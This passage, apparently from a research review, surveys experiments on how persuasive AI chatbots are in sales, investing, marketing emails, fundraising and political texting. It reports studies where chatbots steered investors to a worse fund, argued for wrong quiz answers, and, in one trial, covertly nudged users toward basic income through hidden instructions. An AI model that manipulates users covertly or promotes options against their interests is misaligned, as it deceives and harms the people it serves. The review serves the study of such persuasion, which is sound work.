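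The Google DeepMind study of manipulation comes closer to testing whether AI can get people to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. In its finance experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a small extra bonus, £1 in the UK, which they could keep or stake on an investment strategy they had just chosen. More people staked some of it after talking with a chatbot than after reading cards that argued for one of the funds. In the health experiments, participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, and the chatbot had no significant effect. The funds and supplements were fictitious. The results also differed between the UK, the US and India, with India differing most from the other two, so one country's sales records may be a poor guide to another's.

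### Choosing between two index funds

It is hard to say whether a reader steered to a different novel is worse off. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x units per period, the final values are:

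A = (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

B = (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

G depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers. Whatever the market does, Provider A is better when the amount invested, x, is below about 66.7 units, and Provider B is better above that. For example, an investor who puts in 50 units does better with A, because 48 × 0.91 is 43.7 for A and 44 × 0.97 is 42.7 for B.

Some investors chose alone, and others had an adviser, either a human or a chatbot (GPT-5 mini), who was randomly assigned one of the two providers to promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked that provider.

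| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated affiliation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The unaffiliated chatbot raised that share by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It was more persuasive than ordinary participants in both cases. Its lead over the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked with a professional and the difference when promoting the worse fund could be chance.

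Bad advice misled even people who would have chosen well alone. Among investors who put in at least 67 units per period, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Investors rated the unaffiliated chatbot's bad advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 for its good advice, so a bank couldn't rely on customer ratings to detect bad advice.

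In the bank version, investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference, but it was vaguer than the label on the sponsored books because investors didn't know which fund would earn the bonus.

Under the experiment's payment rule, picking the worse fund cost investors less than 9p on average, whatever amount they invested, while a human adviser stood to gain £2.50. With more at stake, someone choosing a real pension fund might check the fees more carefully. The experiment also couldn't test whether AI persuades people to invest more, because investors chose the amount before receiving any advice.

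### Quiz answers with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in a quiz of ten two-choice questions that paid for correct answers. Some quiz-takers worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz-takers knew that the persuader might be unhelpful.

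People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. A follow-up found no significant overall difference between DeepSeek v3 and the first experiment's human persuaders, though DeepSeek was better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

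Claude's lead over the human persuaders in the share of people following its advice began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, while the humans' success stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Quiz-takers followed Claude's advice less often after a question on which they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that customers may come to trust a sales chatbot less if they catch it giving bad advice.

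### What these experiments leave unmeasured

As in the donation experiment, none of the participants spent their own money. They gave up bonuses or chose how to invest an income the researchers gave them, and people may treat such money more casually than their wages.

The experiments also provide little evidence about repeat custom. The book and fund experiments each covered a single decision, so they can't show whether a customer who discovers the steering will return the product, complain or shop elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could build trust and strengthen persuasion, or make people more sceptical. The quiz results give some support for scepticism, but the quiz lasted only ten questions.

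The experiments also had no competing sellers. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, and Liu and colleagues banned web searches. Disparaging the alternatives may work much less well when customers can check them elsewhere.

Like the opinion experiments, these experiments required participants to engage. Every investor with an adviser had to send at least one message, and chatbot users in the Google DeepMind study had to complete at least five exchanges. The effects would be smaller in a shop where most visitors ignore the chat button.

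## Field experiments in marketing and online retail

In a field experiment, customers spend their own money, can ignore the chatbot and can shop elsewhere. But a company has to run the test, and it decides what data outsiders see. Researchers have run field experiments on AI in search, adverts, emails and sales calls. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reports one on a platform that sells goods through live video. The broadest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues' study of seven experiments at an online retailer.

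### Seven AI tools at one retailer

The retailer runs a marketplace where shoppers in more than 100 countries buy directly from manufacturers. Between September 2023 and June 2024 it tried generative AI in seven parts of its business, each time giving the new version to a random group and the usual service to everyone else. Prices were the same for both groups. Fang and colleagues had detailed records for five of the tools:

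| AI tool | Sample | What the control group had | Change in sales | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | 44,614 shoppers who asked for help | An automatic reply that no customer service was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Translating and rewording searches | 1,849,382 shoppers searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% | +1.2% |
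| Product descriptions | 4,772,937 shoppers who opened the page of a selected product | The existing description, if there was one | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Push notifications | 13,715,528 app users | Messages written by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) | +3.0% |
| Titles of Google adverts | 1,244,016 products | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) | −2.3% (could be chance) |

These are relative changes, and some are tiny in absolute terms. The chatbot raised the conversion rate from 6.0% to 7.3%. The push notifications added about five buyers per 100,000 people, because only 0.16% of the control group bought anything that day.

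The advertising tools did worst. Staff had written about 2,000 different push notifications, and the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million. The extra variety brought in slightly more buyers but no detectable rise in sales, although only about 40% of the treatment group received an AI message. The AI-written advert titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks than the sellers' own. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which had not been trained for advertising, dropped popular phrases such as "New Arrival", and that Google's system may then have shown the adverts less often.

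The retailer's own data scientists supplied the results for the last two tools, without significance tests. An AI agent that helped sellers contest disputed payments raised their success rate by 15%. Live translation for customer service agents in the Philippines raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four tools with positive effects add up to about $5 in extra sales per consumer per year. The estimate generously assumes that a typical consumer asks a pre-purchase question every two months, that the effect measured in search over nine days holds for a whole year, and that the tools' effects don't overlap. The experiments also can't rule out that some customers bought sooner than they otherwise would have.

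Three of the five researchers had ties to the retailer. Kaifu Zhang worked for it during the project, and Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan consulted for it. Its managers chose which tools to test and favoured those they thought most promising, so the results may overstate what AI would do elsewhere in the business. The paper does include the failed advert titles, which is somewhat reassuring.

### The chatbot and human staff

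The chatbot's 16.3% could easily pass for a measure of how well AI sells. But people in the control group had asked a question and received a message saying that nobody could answer it. Some of them may have left in irritation, which would make the chatbot look better. To check this, Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with human agents, and also with a combined service in which the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a human. The differences they report imply these averages:

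| What shoppers got | Share who bought something | Spending per shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reply | 6.0% | $1.69 |
| Chatbot | 7.3% | $1.96 |
| Human agent | 7.4% | $1.89 |
| Chatbot, then a human if needed | 7.8% | $2.11 |

Human agents raised the conversion rate by about 23% over the automatic reply, almost exactly as much as the chatbot did, and the small difference in spending between the two could be chance. So most of the gain probably came from answering the question at all. The retailer had reserved its limited human staff mainly for problems after a purchase, which left many earlier questions unanswered. A chatbot that can answer them is worth a lot to the retailer, but its 16.3% gain is weak evidence that AI is unusually persuasive.

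Shoppers who got the combined service spent 11.5% more than those who got only a human agent, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Everyone in the chatbot test had asked for help, so exposure was complete and the persuasion rate is simple to calculate. The chatbot raised purchases by 1.3 percentage points, and 94% of the control group bought nothing, so the rate is about 1.4%. In the sponsored-book experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade changed the choice of 47% of the people it could have changed. Those readers were choosing which free book to receive, while the shoppers were deciding whether to spend their own money. A chatbot can be very good at influencing which free product people choose and still rarely persuade them to buy something.

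AI can also help human agents instead of replacing them. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* covers a company that gave its chat agents a tool that suggested replies. The company switched the tool on for different agents on different dates in 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. With the tool, agents replied faster and customer sentiment improved. The gain in speed was about a third larger for agents with less than the median tenure of 190 days. The experiment mainly measured reply time and sentiment, so it is evidence that AI makes service smoother, but it doesn't show whether customers bought more.

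### Baskets, returns and new customers

At the retailer Fang and colleagues studied, AI had more effect on whether people bought something than on how much they spent. Average spending per buyer didn't change significantly in any of the five experiments.

The researchers also looked for signs that customers regretted their purchases. The share of orders returned within a year fell by 3.9% with AI-written product descriptions and by 11.4% with AI-written push notifications. Neither the chatbot nor the search tool had a significant effect on returns. Customers with the chatbot were slightly more likely to give four or five stars, though this could be chance.

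This is decent evidence that the descriptions didn't mislead people. The evidence on the chatbot is much weaker, because only 3,076 people in that test bought anything. Their return rate could have been anywhere from about 9% lower to 13% higher than without the chatbot. Fang and colleagues note that some unhappy customers may keep a product because returning it is too much trouble. Ratings may also fail to reflect bad advice, as they did in the index-fund experiment.

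The AI tools raised sales most among less experienced shoppers. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, reports that the chatbot raised conversion by 26% among inexperienced users and about 20% among experienced ones. AI search and descriptions raised sales to inexperienced buyers by up to 8% and made no difference to sales to longer-standing customers. The evidence for this pattern is clearest for search and descriptions, because most of the differences between groups in the chatbot test could be due to chance. Columbia also says that smaller and newer sellers gained more than established ones, but Fang and colleagues found that most of those differences weren't statistically significant.

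The people who would gain most from a chatbot may not be the ones who use it. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) describes who used Wendao, an assistant on the Chinese travel site Ctrip. Adoption was strongest among people with an established relationship with the site, and they tended to use it for exploratory requests that are hard to type into a search box. The study wasn't randomised, so it can't show whether Wendao caused any bookings. But if experienced customers are the most likely to open a chat, offering one to everybody might help newcomers less than Fang and colleagues' results suggest, because everyone in their chatbot test had already asked for help.

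### Information or persuasion

Several of Fang and colleagues' results look like friction reduction. The AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, and made almost no difference for products with longer ones. If the gains came mainly from polished, enticing writing, both groups should have benefited. The search tool made people more likely to click on the products they saw but no more likely to buy after clicking, which suggests it found more suitable products. Shoppers who bought something also looked at about 1.5% fewer products, although this could be due to chance.

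Reducing friction was probably especially valuable in this setting. On a site that matches searches to products in English, a Polish speaker has more to gain from a good translation than an English speaker does. A retailer whose customers already find what they want may see much smaller gains.

Some of the evidence could support either explanation. Inexperienced shoppers may benefit more because they struggle to find things, or because they are easier to persuade. Unchanged basket sizes would fit either a helpful chatbot or one that talks people into buying a single item they didn't want. The fact that the chatbot matched human agents does little to distinguish the explanations, since human agents can persuade too.

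Fang and colleagues say they can't separate the two because each experiment either added AI to a service or left it out. An AI answer may be more informative than the alternative, more attractively written, more credible or more novel, and the experiments measure only the combined effect. The researchers also couldn't read the chatbot's conversations, because the retailer withheld the transcripts for confidentiality and privacy reasons.

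Transcripts would show how often the chatbot answered a factual question and how often it recommended a product. Finding the cause of a sales gain would still require randomly varying the chatbot's instructions. If a version told only to answer questions sold as much as one told to encourage purchases, most of the gain would probably come from reducing friction.

### A sales agent trained on sales conversations

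The retailer in Fang and colleagues' study ran its experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to different groups between May and September 2026. Some visitors got no chatbot, some got Javo, a purpose-built sales agent that Tannenbaum's company sells, and some got GPT-5.2 with the same chat window, catalogue tools and safety filters. On 20 sites that already had staffed chat, a fourth group got the site's human staff.

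Javo is a version of Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, with extra training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The company could link 17.4% of these conversations to their outcomes. Part of the training used 190,000 pairs of replies given at similar points in a conversation to teach the model to prefer the reply that came before a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to make a chatbot more persuasive, but with records of opinion change instead of sales data.

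Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), although only about 8% of visitors messaged it. It also earned 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent. These results imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less per visitor than no chatbot, but this estimate is imprecise, and Tannenbaum doesn't compare those two groups directly. If the loss is real, a capable general-purpose chatbot can put off more customers than it wins over.

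All these figures warrant caution. Tannenbaum is the chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and many of the websites came through his network of clients and agencies. He does not claim to have registered the study or had its statistics independently reviewed, yet an appendix lists deviations from a "registered plan". Two different methods of averaging across websites gave exactly the same estimate and confidence interval. The paper came out in October, but its revenue figures subtract refunds up to 30 October, which would have left almost no time for analysis. Until someone independent has examined the data, the 10% is best treated as a vendor's claim.

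The comparison with human staff agrees with Fang and colleagues' result. Among people who used the chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo bought or booked something or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. The paper sets the margin for counting Javo as no worse than staff at 10% in its design and 7% in its results, and Javo meets both. Javo cost 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for staff.

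AI performed about as well as ordinary sales staff in both field comparisons, but it beat expert debaters and canvassers in the paid contest. One possible reason for the difference is that shoppers start the conversation themselves and often have one question. A good answer may need only a few facts, so the chatbot would gain little from its ability to fit more claims into a conversation.

### Telling customers they are talking to a bot

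Javo's greeting told visitors that it was an AI. An older experiment suggests that this should have greatly reduced purchases. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

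Later evidence suggests that labels reduce sales much less, but neither of the newer studies repeats the 2019 test. Tannenbaum put the AI label on every chatbot in his trial, so he could compare a labelled chatbot with human staff but not measure the label's effect. In the sponsored-book experiment, everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The label told them that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and it had no clear effect on their choices. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels modelled on current e-commerce standards appear too weak to make AI persuasion clear to shoppers.

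Several things could explain the difference. Luo and colleagues found that the label did less harm among customers who had used AI before, and many more people have now. Their bot's calls were also highly structured, and customers may be less likely to think a current chatbot lacks knowledge. Finally, their bot phoned people, who could respond to the label by hanging up. Website visitors choose whether to open a chat, so people who dislike AI may never start one. A conversion rate among chat users leaves those people out, which could make a label look less harmful to sales than it is.

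Luo and colleagues also found that telling customers later in the call that they were talking to a bot reduced the effect. Later disclosure may help sales, but it also means customers give the bot their attention before they learn what it is. A company might record this as a successful change to its disclosure policy.

### Adverts that an algorithm delivers

An advert on social media can persuade only the people an algorithm shows it to. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write adverts for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. The models personalised the adverts by adapting the tone, adding themes relevant to the group or emphasising different parts of the original material. None of these strategies significantly increased engagement compared with adverts that weren't personalised,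 and some reduced it for some groups.

The researchers also surveyed people about how appealing the adverts were, and the answers sometimes didn't match what people did when they saw the adverts on Meta. A company that picks its adverts by survey may therefore pick the wrong ones. The weak link between opinions and petition signatures has a similar consequence, though it is a different problem because appeal isn't the same as agreement.

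Personalised wording also changed who saw the adverts, shifting Meta's delivery toward the intended group by up to 8% even though the researchers gave no targeting instructions. This makes it harder to compare two adverts on a platform. Suppose a camping shop runs one advert about family holidays and another about solo hiking. If the first gets more clicks, its wording may be more persuasive, or Meta may have shown it to people who click more. The shop can't separate these explanations using its advertising records unless the platform randomly assigns users to each advert.

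### Emails, and choosing which ones to send

Email gives a company more control because the company decides who receives each message. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago tested AI-written emails with Wine Access, an online wine shop. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, one trial covered about 27,500 customers for two weeks. Some got daily newsletters written by staff writers, some got AI-written newsletters that a writer had reviewed or edited, and a holdout group got none.

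All the newsletters roughly doubled purchase rates compared with sending nothing, and customers responded similarly to each kind. Without the human-written version, the shop might have credited the AI with the whole effect. The AI's newsletters did cost far less to produce.

*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three randomised experiments with more than a million users at a video game company, in which AI seemed to improve emails. Emails revised by AI raised opening rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%, but the effects on long-term customer retention varied. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes another test on over a million users. The researchers called their results encouraging but not definitive and planned a rerun with more statistical power, so the effects of email wording can evidently be too small to measure reliably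 even with a million users.

AI can write many more emails than a company can test, so Wreetabrata Kar of Penn State and three colleagues developed a way to screen them, published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in August 2026. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Kar explains that an AI model first turns each of a company's past emails into a set of numbers representing its meaning, so two differently worded offers of free shipping get similar numbers. The method then uses the measured effects of past emails on purchases to predict how well a similar new email will do. If a new email is too unlike anything the company has sent, the method makes no prediction and the researchers recommend an ordinary randomised test.

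Salvador (2026) reports in *AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say* that the team applied the method to 3.3 million observations from 34 campaigns, and that the method did better than standard approaches on data it hadn't seen and in real use. The number of campaigns matters more than the number of observations for judging how widely the method applies, because there are only 34 campaigns' worth of messages to learn from. An earlier paper by members of the team also used 34 emails, which a women's clothing company sent to 1.3 million customers over 45 days, according to the University of Rochester's Simon Business School.

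The researchers also asked an AI model to choose the five best of its own emails, and the method predicted that these would do poorly. Nobody observed the sales, but the prediction suggests that a model that can write plausible marketing doesn't necessarily know what a particular company's customers will respond to. The company's own records may be more useful for that.

Marketers who send only the emails whose effects the method can predict may also miss unusual ones that work. Salvador describes a birthday greeting so unlike the retailer's usual promotions that the method couldn't reliably predict its effect. The greeting increased customers' spending more than any other email.

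Some marketing software now includes random assignment. In September 2026, Braze, which sells customer-messaging software, released a tool that lets AI agents choose the wording and timing of messages for each customer. *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing* (Mills, 2026) reports that the tool requires a randomised control group, whose members receive random combinations of the same options. Comparing the two groups shows whether the AI chooses better than chance, but not whether the messages increase sales, because the control group gets messages too. Measuring that would also require a group of customers who receive no messages.

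## Field experiments in fundraising and political canvassing

Charities and political campaigns ran randomised field experiments long before they had chatbots. People in those trials could throw away the letter or shut the door, and human persuaders usually achieved much less than they do in experiments with paid participants.

### Letters and doorsteps

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 people who had already given to a liberal non-profit in the US. A third got an ordinary letter. The rest got a letter saying that another donor would add one, two or three dollars for every dollar they gave. The match offer raised the share of people who donated from 1.8% to 2.2%, and raised revenue per letter by 19%, from about 81 cents to 97 cents. A three-dollar match worked no better than a one-dollar match.

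A matching offer is a useful benchmark, although it isn't purely persuasion because it works partly like a discount. In letters sent only to an organisation's past supporters, it brought in about four more donors per 1,000 letters. A charity would need about 19,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gain that small.

People who give at the door may do so partly because refusing is awkward. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) tested this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Fundraisers visited thousands of households near Chicago, some of which got a flyer the day before saying when the visit would happen. The flyer cut the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, and most of the lost donations were under $10. The researchers estimated that saying no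 cost people the equivalent of $3.80 when the charity was local and $1.40 when it was from another state. They also estimated that the visits left households worse off on average.

A donation record doesn't show whether someone was glad to give $5 or gave it to make the fundraiser leave. Chatbots probably get fewer donations from people who just want the conversation to end, because closing a chat window doesn't feel rude. For the same reason, the AI's win over AppcoUK's canvassers in a typed contest is limited evidence about face-to-face fundraising.

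### AI fundraisers

Randomised field trials in which a chatbot asks people for their own money are hard to find. The closest evidence, from experiments in which researchers supplied the money, is mixed.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), 658 participants divided a fixed bonus among charities after reading appeals written by humans or by AI. The AI's appeals did better, but whether a human or an AI wrote the appeal explained only about 0.2% of the variation in donations. Because the bonus was fixed, giving more to one charity left less for the others, so the experiment mainly measured which charity got the money, much as the sponsored-book experiment measured which book people chose.

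*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that AI advice did not increase donations. Participants decided how to split money between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation after advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. They gave £25.80 on average after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and was more likely to share facts about the charity. Facts and length seem to explain much of AI's success at changing opinions, but they didn't increase donations here. One possible reason is that the AI was helping people decide rather than trying to get a donation.

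The non-profit Tech for Campaigns found in 2023 that AI-written campaign fundraising emails raised 3.5 times more per work hour, according to *Democratic Campaigns Expand Use of AI Tools for Outreach and Fundraising*. That figure depends on staff time as well as persuasion. An AI draft that brought in as much as a human one but took two hours to prepare instead of seven would also raise 3.5 times more per hour.

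### Campaign contact and deep canvassing

There is more evidence on political campaigns, and it is more discouraging for persuaders. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on visits, calls, mail and adverts with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero.

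They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put unusual effort into finding persuadable people. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect had faded by the time people voted. Persuasion was easier in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Similarly, the paid AI experiments found small effects on support for Trump and Harris and much larger ones on support for legalising psychedelics.

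Deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories, has done better. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested deep canvassing conversations of about ten minutes with voters in South Florida. A comparison group talked with canvassers about recycling. Deep canvassing reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect persisted three months later.

To find those voters, the researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters inviting them to take an online survey, and 1,825 completed it. Canvassers then visited these people, and 501 came to the door and took part. That is about 27%, which is very high by the standards of political texting, but everyone the canvassers visited had already answered a long survey.

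Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, later tested what made the method work. In one experiment, canvassers who only argued for their position on immigration had no detectable effect. Canvassers who made the same arguments but also exchanged stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

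This is almost the reverse of what the levers study found for chatbots, where giving facts worked best and deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. One possible reason is that attitudes towards a group of people depend less on facts than views on housing policy do. Another is that a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. A technique that works for human canvassers may not work for AI, and vice versa.

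### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

None of these fundraising and canvassing trials involved AI. The trial by Velez and colleagues is probably the best test so far of political persuasion by a chatbot that people use for their own purposes. Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation.

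The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Participants were more politically engaged than registered voters overall and more likely to be Democrats. They could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could import a summary of their preferences from their usual AI assistant.

The covert assistant's hidden instructions limited it to mentioning basic income once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A second model checked the result, and the platform deleted some closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

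After five weeks, the assistant had brought up basic income with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest, along with suggested questions about money and the economy. The share reached 60% over the remaining three weeks. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken 11 more weeks. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

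Velez and colleagues ran several checks on why the effect was so small. The models were able to persuade people in a separate paid experiment, where one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Lack of repetition doesn't seem to be the main reason for the small effect either. When users were split into thirds by how many openings their earlier conversations offered, the top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third's attitudes moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up.

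Timing may matter more. The effect was 0.099 for the roughly one quarter of final-survey respondents who had a conversation with a natural opening in the previous 24 hours, compared with 0.059 for those who had one in the previous week. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about during the trial, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with an effect that fades within days.

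Although the instructions were deliberately mild, users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent didn't clearly fall, but the message count isn't very reassuring because the researchers paid people $4 for each week they held ten conversations.

More forceful persuasion would probably have annoyed users more. Velez and colleagues generated the replies that an openly persuasive version would have sent to 437 real opening messages. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. The score only predicts users' preferences, but it suggests why an AI company might hesitate to make its AI persuade more forcefully.

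### How far the trial generalises

The trial covered only basic income, which the researchers chose because they expected people to be easy to persuade on it. Few politicians talk about basic income, and it has had supporters in both parties. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election. Paying people to use the assistant probably also increased the effect.

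Other features of the study could have made its estimate too low. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade, which worked in the levers study. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive material. The first result was so small that the researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for a month later, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

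The estimate is also less precise than the headline suggests. In votes, the 1-point covert effect has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. The trial makes a large covert effect look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a 3-point shift, which would decide many elections.

The main obstacle in the trial was that voters seldom raise political subjects themselves. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, 0.04% of conversations touched on abortion and 0.3% on immigration. Sales chatbots avoid this obstacle because customers raise the subject. Someone who opens a chat on a camping site is very likely to want camping gear, so the chatbot can mention a sponsored tent in its first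 reply.

A smaller experiment on the same platform, run before the main trial, shows how much this could matter. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, hidden instructions told it to present social media favourably, and the rest got a balanced view. That one slanted task moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of passing mentions, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The persuasion was covert in both experiments, but in the smaller one users were already discussing social media.

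This is still far from a sale. The researchers assigned the subject and paid people to discuss it, and participants could agree that social media has benefits without spending money. The shoppers in Fang and colleagues' study raised the subject themselves by asking a retailer's chatbot for help, and the chatbot increased the share who bought something by only 1.3 percentage points. Customers who start the conversation will see the chatbot's messages, but they may still not want to spend their money.

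General-purpose assistants fall somewhere in between. A company that wanted its assistant to favour certain products would have to wait for people to ask what to buy, and it could see from its logs how often they do.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI openly before the 2026 US midterm elections, mostly in text messages. A person usually writes the first text, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies (Javaid 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used the chatbots anyway. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns load the models with approved material, and some of the chatbots try to change voters' minds while others mainly record what voters care about.

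Very few voters reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, citing CBS News, gives a figure of 1.7% for one campaign. Two other sets of numbers make that look plausible, and perhaps a little high:

| Sender | Texts sent or voters texted | Replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One midterm campaign, cited by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
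| Vector Political, a texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% per text |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), and Vector's come from Javaid. Vector also told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, which looks inconsistent with its totals, but both could be true if the firm texts each voter several times. With five texts per voter, 2.5 million texts would reach 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would be a 5% response rate. It is therefore worth asking whether a reply rate counts texts or people.

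If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. If each conversation raises a voter's chance of supporting the campaign's side by 10 percentage points, the campaign gains 170 supporters, or 0.17% of the people it texted. At Wisconsin's reply rate, it would gain about 90.

Ten points is a generous assumption. Chatbots shift views on policy questions by about that much straight after a conversation, but their effects on support for candidates are much smaller. At 2 points, the campaign would gain 34 supporters. The people who reply may also be unusual, since some may already support the candidate and others may want an argument. Neither Javaid nor Wisconsin Public Radio reports how many replies just asked the sender to stop.

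Voters are also tired of campaign texts, and a better chatbot can't persuade people who delete its first message. One woman in Ohio told Javaid that she got up to five texts a day, and Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

Telling voters that they are texting with an AI may not matter much. Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to say so in the first message. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a representative of the texting firm Convos says that, anecdotally, some people reply more readily when they know. Chen and colleagues have better evidence on what happens once a conversation starts. Their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself to participants as an AI or as a human, but the experiment couldn't show whether the label discourages people from replying.

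Ordinary texts can work without a conversation. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters in Rhode Island and Ohio*, report on a single message asking inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of the voters who got the text updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who didn't get it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the text produced about 1,000 extra updates per 100,000 people, roughly six times the 170 supporters in the example above. Prompting someone to complete a simple task is easier than changing their vote, and the prompt reaches everyone who reads the message.

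### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign can live with a low reply rate if texts are cheap. Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot and with video adverts. In their tuition experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher had done as well as the chatbot. They treated the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks as votes, and divided the cost of each conversation or advert view by the effect:

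| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
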